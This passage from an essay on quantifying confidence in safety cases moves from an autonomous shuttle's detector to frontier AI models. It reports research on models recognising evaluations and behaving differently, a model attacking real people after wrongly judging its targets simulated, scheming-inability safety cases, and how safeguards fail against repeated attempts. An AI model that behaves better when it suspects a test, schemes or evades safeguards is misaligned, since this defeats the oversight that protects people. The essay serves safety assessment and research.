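Invented figures for the shuttle show how this can happen. After the road test, the assessor is 95% sure that the written definition of a pedestrian in danger is right. The assessor is 98% confident that the detector meets its limit if the definition is right, and 40% confident if it is wrong, which gives an overall confidence of 95.1% in the detector. The detector then passes the developer's verification against the same definition. Any detector would pass against a wrong definition, but suppose that an imperfect detector passes against the right one only 20% of the time, however good it is. A pass is then five times as likely if the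 definition is wrong, so the assessor's belief that it is wrong rises from 5% to 21%, and confidence in the detector falls to 86%.

The result changes if good detectors are more likely than bad ones to pass verification. If detectors that meet the limit pass 80% of the time when checked against the right definition, and the others pass 10% of the time, a pass raises confidence from 95.1% to 96.0%. In the original model, every imperfect program is equally likely to pass, and a pass is good evidence mainly because the program might be perfect. Nobody expects a learned detector to be perfect, so in that model a pass could only make the assessor more suspicious of the specification.

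Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that lead to this result, but they advise scepticism towards anyone who claims 99% confidence from two arguments that each give 90%.

### One argument in three formal methods

Researchers have proposed several general methods for such calculations. A simple safety argument is enough to compare them. Its claim is that the detector meets its limit, and its evidence is a clean road test and a favourable review of the development records. Either piece of evidence alone would give 90% confidence in the claim.

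A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it and a table of probabilities for each. Suppose the assessor starts at 50%, a detector that meets the limit always passes both checks, and one that doesn't passes each check 1 time in 9. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 9 for each pass:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times 9\times 9 = 81 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{confidence} = \frac{81}{82} = 98.8\%$$

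The network can also include an assumption that both checks share. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the labelling instructions are wrong, in which case every detector passes both checks. If each check alone still gives 90% confidence, a bad detector must pass each one 6.4% of the time when the instructions are right. Its chance of passing both is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.064², or 5.4%, and the combined confidence is only 94.9%. The remaining doubt is four times as large as it would be without the shared assumption, even though each check alone gives the same confidence as before.

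The tables are hard to fill in correctly. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a network for software testing whose probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air". They report 99.49% confidence in the software after it passes its tests, but their printed inputs give 99.8%. Those inputs also imply 98.5% confidence before any testing, so most of the final confidence comes from the starting beliefs.

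Dempster–Shafer theory allows part of the belief drawn from a source to stay uncommitted. For instance, a noisy sensor may show that a traffic light is red or yellow without showing which. For the shuttle, the evidence from each source gives a mass of 0.9 to "meets the limit" and 0.1 to "either", which covers both meeting and not meeting it. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for each pair of statements, one from each source, and assigns the product to the outcomes that both statements allow. Only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 stays uncommitted, so the belief in the claim is 0.99.

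Conflicting evidence is harder to handle. Suppose the reviewer instead puts 0.6 on "meets the limit", 0.3 on "does not" and 0.1 on "either". A mass of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 now falls on a contradiction. Dempster's rule discards this mass and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.945, higher than the 0.9 from the road test alone. A variant by Ronald Yager treats the contradictory mass as uncommitted and gives 0.69. A sceptical review can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on the rule. Bloomfield and Rushby take the many competing rules as a sign that researchers have not settled how to apply the theory.

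Subjective logic expresses an opinion as belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume without evidence. The opinion can come from counts of r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

A belief of 0.9 with no disbelief corresponds to 18 favourable observations. If two independent sources each give this belief, cumulative fusion adds their observations, and the total of 36 gives a belief of 0.947. If the sources are dependent, averaging fusion leaves the belief at 0.9.

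| Method | Two independent sources | Two sources that share something |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 98.8% | 94.9%, with a 5% chance of a shared error |
| Dempster's rule | 99% | The rule does not apply |
| Subjective logic | 94.7% | 90% |

The Bayesian percentage is a probability, while the other two measure only the belief assigned to the claim. With a base rate of 50%, the subjective-logic results correspond to probabilities of 97.4% and 95%.

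### Subjective logic for a whole argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) extends subjective logic from single steps to an entire safety argument. Every claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the argument's diagram gets an opinion. Every link gets two, one for how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true and one for how credible it is if the premise is false. A program multiplies the opinions on subclaims that must all hold, combines those on alternatives with a matching "or" operation, and fuses opinions from several sources on the same claim. Assessors can leave an assumption attached to a claim as a condition, or include their doubt about it in the result.

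In the worked example, three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each link has a belief of 0.95. The top claim then has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim would reach only 0.86, because uncertainty about the links accumulates. An assessor can use this to see when better evidence would no longer help and the reasoning needs work.

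Multiplication and cumulative fusion both assume that the opinions rest on separate evidence. Herd and colleagues admit that this is often false, for example when several metrics use the same data set or the same model. This is normal for the shuttle, whose miss rate, robustness score and comparison with earlier versions may all come from the same labelled recordings. If two reports use the same 18 favourable observations, cumulative fusion counts them as 36. Averaging fusion avoids this, but adds nothing for observations that appear in only one report. Herd and colleagues suggest representing shared sources explicitly, but leave that for future work. The number of opinions somebody has to supply also grows as the argument gets larger.

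### Judging soundness first

In Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, Assurance 2.0, assessors look for defeaters before they calculate confidence. Defeaters are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might be wrong. Assessors also judge whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the conclusion. If not, the developer has to repair the argument before anyone calculates confidence. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, automate part of this search by translating the claims into logical rules and checking them for gaps and contradictions. In one example, a case that a driver is safe includes a testimonial that praises his driving but mentions a minor accident, which contradicts another claim that he has had no accidents.

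Assessors then weigh each piece of evidence E for a claim C with a confirmation measure, such as one due to I. J. Good:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(E\mid C)}{\Pr(E\mid \text{not } C)}$$

A detector that misses 1 person in 100,000 has a 74% chance of passing the shuttle's road test, and one with a miss rate just over the limit has a 5% chance. The ratio of these chances is about 15, and its base-10 logarithm is 1.17. If 95% of good detectors and 90% of bad ones come with a complete file of development records, the ratio for the file is 1.06, with a logarithm of 0.02. The logarithms of independent pieces of evidence add, so it would take about fifty such files to match one road test. A complete file is therefore very weak direct evidence about the failure probability, though it can impress an assessor.

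Once the evidence has passed this check, the assessor estimates the probability of the claim given the evidence. In the small argument, that is again 90% for each source. For two diverse arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the two 10% doubts, which gives 99% confidence. They then multiply this by the assessor's confidence in a side-claim that the arguments are diverse. If that confidence is also 90%, the result is 89.1%, lower than the 90% from either source alone.

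Their own example has the same problem. Testing gives 95% confidence in the main claim and static analysis gives 90%. If the two arguments are diverse, the combined confidence is 99.5%, which they multiply by the 90% confidence in diversity to get 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when this side-claim is doubtful. But the multiplication treats the main claim as false whenever the arguments are not diverse, even though the assessor would still have the testing. Using testing's 95% in that case gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

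The rule must also suit how the subclaims relate to each other. For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby list combined confidences from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the rule.

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
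| Each covers an equal and separate part of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each supports the conclusion alone, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the conclusion alone, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Averaging confidence across conditions is right for a claim about the next encounter, which happens either in daylight, in rain or at night, but wrong for the claim that the detector meets its limit in all three. If confidence is 95% for each condition, the average is also 95%, but confidence that the detector meets its limit in all three may be only 85%.

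### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway tested twelve published methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. For many of the methods, they took the inventors' own example, changed the inputs and checked whether the answer still made sense.

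One example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had dealt with every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.460% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.01%, meaning the list was almost certainly incomplete, and the result was still 86.404%. In another case, a method that averages confidence gave 72.5% for two subclaims, one at 95% and one at 50%. When they divided the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, the result rose to 90.9%, although the system and the evidence were the same. In a third case, the result for nineteen strong subclaims and one very weak one did not reveal the weak one.

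Such errors are dangerous if assessors treat a claim as true once the calculated belief in it passes a threshold, an idea described by Nešić et al. (2021). With a threshold of 85%, the system whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete would pass.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an argument with a nearly worthless subclaim would fail their soundness check before any calculation. If someone did calculate, multiplying by the confidence in the hazard list would give 0.009%. They call the example with ten subclaims contrived, because each tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign.

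The reply about the hazard list is convincing. The reply about splitting is right for test campaigns but not for hazards, because a developer could list a dark coat, a dark jacket and a dark jumper separately and claim 95% for each. The soundness check also depends on an assessor rejecting the weak subclaim, and people may disagree about whether to reject one at 70%, even though nobody would accept one at 0.01%.

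Graydon and Holloway also made a broader criticism, which the answers to their counterexamples do not resolve. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The techniques' inventors usually presented one example with a plausible answer, instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

### What safety engineers use, and what the methods cost

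In interviews, 19 practitioners said they mostly gain confidence in other ways. They most often had colleagues review the argument, looked for defeaters, or compared it with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Barriers to using any formal method included the extra work, poor guidance, results that depended on who did the assessment, and doubts about whether to trust the method.

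In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (June 2026), Diemert and Weber estimated the extra work for a Bayesian network method, a Dempster–Shafer method and their own method, Certus. In Certus, the assessor describes beliefs in words such as "low" or "certain" and writes rules for combining these beliefs. Their model argument has about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, similar in size to six published cases. They assumed that software would fill in sensible defaults for four steps out of five.

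| Method | Decisions, typical case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

The hour estimates assume five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine beliefs. Diemert and Weber chose both times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations. Most of the gap between 14 and 26 hours arises because the Dempster–Shafer method needs two ratings for each piece of evidence, each counted at five minutes. If an assessor gave both ratings in five minutes, that method would take about 15 hours.

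By these estimates, effort seems a weak objection, because even 26 hours is little compared with a 150-day road test. However, someone who writes down a number in five minutes has hardly had time to justify it.

### Including scope and label errors in the test result

A less ambitious approach starts from the test result and corrects it for specific weaknesses. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Michael Kläs and three colleagues do this for the stop-sign component mentioned earlier, which may miss a sign without a warning on at most 0.2% of occasions and meets 0.05% of its inputs outside the intended scope. Their full calculation also includes labelling errors and whatever the system detects while running. With one small correction, it is

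$$\text{pfd} \le (1-o)\,(t+\ell)\,(1-c) + o\,(1-g)$$

Here t is the upper limit on the failure rate, obtained from the tests, ℓ is the share of wrong labels, and o is the share of use outside the intended scope, such as driving in France with a component tested in Germany. The monitor catches a share c of failures within the scope, and the system recognises a share g of out-of-scope uses. The formula counts every unrecognised out-of-scope use as a failure and assumes that every wrong label hides a failure.

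In the example, the monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at 99.99% confidence. Satellite positioning reveals almost every trip abroad, and these trips make up half of the out-of-scope use. The table shows the highest failure rate the tests can support while the component still meets its target.

| What the calculation includes | Perfect labels | 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
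|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor for failures as well | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A location check as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The calculation can therefore justify accepting a component that would be rejected on test results alone. It can also expose a claim made without accounting for wrong labels. With 100,000 test images, accounting for wrong labels alone lowers the number of misses allowed from just under 149 to just under 64.

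The paper recommends using general detectors of unfamiliar images but leaving them out of the calculation, because nobody can measure what share of out-of-scope inputs they catch. A location check can be included because its effect is easy to estimate. The 30% detection rate comes from failures that the labels revealed, and the monitor may do worse on failures hidden by wrong labels. If it caught none of the hidden failures, the 0.11% in the third row would fall to about 0.07%.

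Combining several uncertain estimates also lowers the guaranteed confidence. The example uses 99.99% throughout, so combining three estimates lowers it only to 99.97%. But if the shuttle's assessor had three estimates at 95%, adding their 5% doubts would leave only 85%. To keep the total at 95%, each estimate would need a confidence level of 98.3%. Suppose also that 2 in 100,000 encounters are out of scope and wrong labels hide another 3 in 100,000. The tests then have to support a limit of 5 in 100,000 instead of 10. Together, the stricter limit and higher confidence level increase the road test from 29,956 clean encounters to about 82,000.

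### Numbers and arguments together

Some weaknesses can't be quantified in a way that anyone could defend. Burton and Herd argue in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) that a safety case for a learned component needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative arguments, because the two address different kinds of uncertainty. They use Dow's four-level scale of uncertainty.

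| Level | Source of the uncertainty | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world | Which people step out, and when |
| 2 | Limited data | How far a clean test of 29,956 encounters narrows down the miss rate |
| 3 | Incomplete or invalid evidence | Whether the test included enough fog |
| 4 | Poor understanding of the system and its surroundings | Whether anybody knows which kinds of encounter defeat the detector |

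Statistics can measure the uncertainty at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, an assessor may still be able to state a subjective probability. At level 4, people can sometimes rank explanations as more or less credible, but a precise probability would have no basis. An assessor can therefore learn little from a narrow confidence interval about the gap between the estimated and real failure rates if that gap comes mainly from levels 3 and 4.

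Burton and Herd build on a practice of attaching a separate confidence argument to each important step in a safety case. The argument may support a description of the context, such as the list of conditions on the shuttle's loop; a piece of evidence, such as the labels; or the inference from a test result to a claim. For each step, the developer has to give reasons for believing it, identify the remaining doubts and explain why they are small enough to accept. The developer revises these arguments after deployment, as operation reveals conditions that nobody had considered.

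The development records are therefore more useful as support for the road test's assumptions than as direct evidence about the miss rate. They support one of these assumptions if they show that two people labelled every encounter separately and checked their work against the laser scanner. The expert's letter can help in the same way if it explains why fog is the only weather on the loop that the test might have missed.

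With this approach, two assessors can read the same qualitative argument and disagree about whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, and no calculation will settle the disagreement. The fault tree also still needs a single number for the detector. If someone can put a defensible upper limit on each remaining doubt, adding the limits is the safest way to get that number because it requires no assumption about dependence. Otherwise, the developer may have to restrict the shuttle's use, for instance by keeping it in the depot on foggy days.

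## Numerical safety claims about general-purpose AI models

All six premises of the shuttle's argument are weaker for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The shuttle's detector does one job on one route, while users can ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything. Developers also use these models to build agents that carry out long tasks by running programs, searching files and sending messages. Companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models have begun to write safety cases for them, usually about catastrophic harms such as large cyberattacks.

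| Premise | Problem for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| 1. The target is right | Nobody has agreed how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, and there is no accident record to start from |
| 2. The prior is justified | Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it |
| 3. Tests represent real use | Uses are open-ended, some users look for failures, and the model may recognise a test |
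| 4. Testers recognise failures, and demands are independent | Many tasks have no single correct answer, and all copies of a model share its faults |
| 5. The system stays as tested | Instructions, tools and memory change, and the supplier may update the model |
| 6. The assessor combines evidence soundly | Most of the evidence comes from similar tests of behaviour |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these problems. Evaluators often have no stable ground truth, so they compare a model with people or older systems that nobody certified. When a company builds a product on another company's model, that model may change without notice. A safety case for the model itself would help the company building the product, but developers don't currently supply one, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable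 Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

### Claims about a single agent

For an agent, a demand is a whole run, including all its messages and actions. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, points out that anyone claiming a failure rate has to specify a probability distribution over runs, the equivalent of the operational profile. A published set of test runs does not supply that distribution. The distribution can also change when somebody changes the model or its instructions, tools, permissions or users.

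Huang applied several checks to 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company. The benchmark scored 231 of them as failures. Checking the runs against the company's written rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further checks raised it to 407. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. The failure rate is therefore 51% by the benchmark's scoring, or 89% if every flag is a real failure. Huang does not treat the 49 unflagged runs as evidence of compliance.

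A separate program can give a much stronger guarantee about one forbidden action by blocking it whenever the agent proposes it. The guarantee is exact if every action passes through the program and the program's records are correct. However, blocking actions cannot make the agent do something it should do.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a similar limit. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. For instance, an agent that accumulates memory is no longer quite the same system that testers examined a week earlier. The researchers think that if the methods mature, testers can still support narrow claims, such as those about a bounded set of missions or about how much results vary between runs.

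A company could therefore fix an agent's tools and permissions, test it on a random sample of real customer requests, and use the same arithmetic as for the shuttle. That stops working when users look for failures, because an attacker chooses the demands and there is no fixed operational profile. Suppose a safeguard against dangerous requests fails 1 time in 10,000. Someone who tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting past it, and can then publish the wording that worked. A claim about misuse would have to be about something else, such as how many hours a skilled attacker needs.

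The large number of requests is also a problem when a single failure can be catastrophic. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, one catastrophic failure per century is a failure probability of about 1 in 3.7 trillion per request. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher would take about 11 trillion requests without a failure. Evaluators also cannot run a test in which failure would cause a real catastrophe, so they have to simulate one.

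### When the model recognises a test

Unlike the shuttle's detector, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases during pre-release testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

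Let s be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, a its failure rate when it does, and b its failure rate when it doesn't:

$$\text{failure rate in testing} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there is close to b. Suppose s is 96% and, in the worst case, suspicion prevents every failure, so a is zero. A series of 29,956 clean tests then includes only about 1,200 in which the model had no suspicion, and these support a limit on b of about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. In the terms used for distribution shift, unsuspecting runs are 25 times as common in use as in testing. If the model recognised every test, clean results would put no limit on b.

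A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, so the worst case may be far from the truth. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes how often a model recognises tests from how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and reported that 43% of the transcripts showed signs that recognition had shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

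Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence about a model than a passed one, which may show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

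A random sample of real use would avoid the problem, because nothing would distinguish the test cases from the rest. Developers can replay a sample of past conversations, but the model could have caused a catastrophe in hardly any of them.

### A probability for a cyber safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five colleagues tried to put a probability on part of a frontier safety case. They used a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This depends on the claims that the model would not make attackers more effective at known kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds.

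Nobody can test a model on attacks that don't exist yet, so the second claim relies partly on a response plan. Under this plan, monitoring would detect any new kind of attack within one day, and the developer would revise the safety case within five more days and take the model offline within another day. A separate argument, based on past attacks, is that a new one would not cause over $1 billion of damage in seven days.

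For illustration, the team assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three steps of the plan. They then included four assumptions that link the evidence to the conclusion, and got an overall confidence of 20% by multiplying the confidences and zero by adding up the doubts. An overall confidence of 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, which are only a fragment of a much larger safety case.

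The team rated eight doubts about the template with a different method, the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Here the experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst over up to five rounds. Seven doubts received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, received 19%.

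If these doubts were independent and any one of them would defeat the argument, the argument would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of surviving them all. Even if the doubts overlapped as much as possible, its chance would be at most 27%. The team expects further work on the safety case would remove or reduce most of the doubts.

Ten runs of the procedure gave similar answers, but runs of the same model share its errors. The team tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found it better calibrated than Metaculus, a forecasting website. This result is encouraging for ordinary forecasts but does little to support confidence of 99.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that forecasts made at that level are right at least 99.3% of the time would take 427 correct ones in a row. Nobody will soon learn the right answer to a question such as whether executives would withdraw a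 profitable model.

The team also found obstacles unrelated to the panel. The steps of the response plan depend on the same budget, staff and information, so their failures may not be independent. Adding a justified but slightly uncertain claim always lowers the calculated confidence, so a more thorough safety case can look worse. If monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, someone has to estimate the harm without knowing what the attack would be. The team concluded that trying to calculate confidence can improve a safety case, but left open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

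### Proxy tests for dangerous abilities

The follow-up examined a safety case published by Google DeepMind, which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The company tested both abilities on substitute tasks and argued that the model lacked at least one.

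*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and, for each of two abilities, asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. For both abilities, the results moderately confirmed that the model did not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the ability in actual use.

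Tests that are a weak proxy for an ability can add little evidence about whether a model has it. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it still fails 50% of the time because the tasks match real situations poorly. If a model fails, an assessor who was 80% confident that it lacks the ability should become only 88% confident. More tests with the same weakness would add even less.

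The reviewers gave no such figures. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreement was about whether the tasks measured the right thing, and more precise arithmetic would not settle that. They added that DeepMind had no proof that the model had performed as well as it could on the tests.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million through a software error in 2012, but that loss is below the $1 billion threshold they had adopted for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case alone still casts doubt on DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm.

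### Forecasting rare outputs

Other research tries to get more information from each test. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast dangerous outputs that are too rare to appear in testing. They estimate the probability that each test request would produce such an output. For a specific text, they can calculate this probability from the model's predictions for each successive word, which lets them measure probabilities far too small to detect by sampling answers.

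They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases. The score −ln(−ln p) turns each probability p into a number whose highest values often follow a simple pattern: the top score rises by a constant amount each time the number of requests is multiplied by ten. If pₙ is the highest probability among n requests, this means that

$$\ln\frac{1}{p_n} \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

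where C and k come from fitting the riskiest requests in the test. The next table uses invented measurements for the first two rows and the formula for the others.

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a dangerous output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 |
| 10 million | 1 in 15 |

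If the testers had asked for only one answer to each of the 1,000 requests, they would almost certainly have seen nothing dangerous. They could then have claimed an average failure rate below about 3 in 1,000, without learning that a million requests would probably include one with a 1 in 60 chance of a dangerous answer.

Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to a thousand times the number of requests they had tested. The forecasts still depend heavily on the fitted curve. If the first measurement in the table had been 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a billion, the forecast for a million requests would be 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

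The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tests, so it can forecast how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, but not the effect of a new kind of attack. If a model recognised the tests and behaved better on them, every measured probability of failure would be too low, and so would the estimates extrapolated from them.

### Risk models of misuse

A failure rate alone doesn't show how much harm would follow. Quantitative risk models of misuse therefore describe the whole path from an attacker's first attempt to the damage:

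$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts each} \times \Pr(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}$$

In December 2025 a team from the nonprofit SaferAI, including Steve Barrett and Malcolm Murray, published nine such models for cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps. Human experts in a Delphi study and simulated experts based on language models used benchmark scores to estimate how AI's abilities would change the numbers in each model. The team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of results. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective, and extended them to more targets.

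Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $1 million of harm per success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, increases the attempts per group by half and doubles the success rate, the expected harm rises to $60 million a year. But if each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of 3, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 if all the errors are in the same direction, or typically by a factor of about 9 if they are independent.

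An estimate this uncertain cannot certify a model, but it can still guide decisions. If most of the uncertainty comes from the success rate, evaluators know to measure that next. The hardest step is predicting success against a real target from a benchmark score, because few people have data on both. DeepMind's proxy tasks raise the same problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed replacing most testing with proof. Their approach, which they called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

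- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system plans the output of a country's power stations. The world model gives probabilities for demand, weather and equipment failures. The specification allows a blackout on at most 1 day in 10,000. For each plan, the verifier checks a proof that the plan stays within this limit, and a gatekeeper program blocks any plan without a valid proof. The verifier doesn't rely on tests of the AI system's behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the system can tell when it is being tested.

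The guarantee holds only if the world model is right. As with claims about ordinary software, a 1% chance that the world model is wrong would raise the proven limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that the gap between model and world makes strong guarantees unrealistic for the threats people worry about most. Proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a model of human biology accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Even a perfect model would require measuring the starting conditions more precisely than anyone can. Supporters of such guarantees reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and err toward overestimating danger, and that the system can switch to a safe mode when observations stop matching the model.

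The reply works for power grids, where engineers already have good models and a clear definition of a blackout. It is much less convincing for a chatbot because, even with better automated proof, a world model would have to predict how millions of people respond to what they read, and the specification would have to define every harmful response.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. In late 2025, ARIA dropped a planned £18 million grant for an organisation that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. Because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, ARIA chose instead to expand the mathematical toolkit that those models could use to build world models, write specifications and check proofs. This change makes practical sense, but it moves the programme further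 from demonstrating a complete guaranteed system soon. Nobody has yet used the approach to bound the risk from a general-purpose model.

### What developers and reviewers conclude now

Developers mostly state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated it "unlikely" that the company's models had strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they had severe, pervasive misalignment nobody knew about. It rated safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

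These words can stand for a wide range of probabilities. Suppose one reader puts the chances of strong covert capabilities, hidden misalignment and failed safeguards at 5%, 1% and 30%, and another puts them at 30%, 10% and 45%. Multiplying gives 0.015% for the first reader and 1.35% for the second, which is 90 times as high. Multiplying may also understate the risk, because a misaligned model with strong covert capabilities is the kind most likely to defeat the safeguards.

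Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

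The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Still, the review separates whether the risk is low from whether the developer's evidence shows that it is, two questions that a single word such as "low" combines.

Other METR reviews draw a similar distinction. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

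Safety that depends on a model's limited capabilities does not last long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks, mostly software-related, that models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. The developer is also working to improve many of the abilities that the safety case assumes the model lacks. An argument from inability therefore needs an expiry date or a specified test result that would invalidate it.

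### Whether to demand numbers

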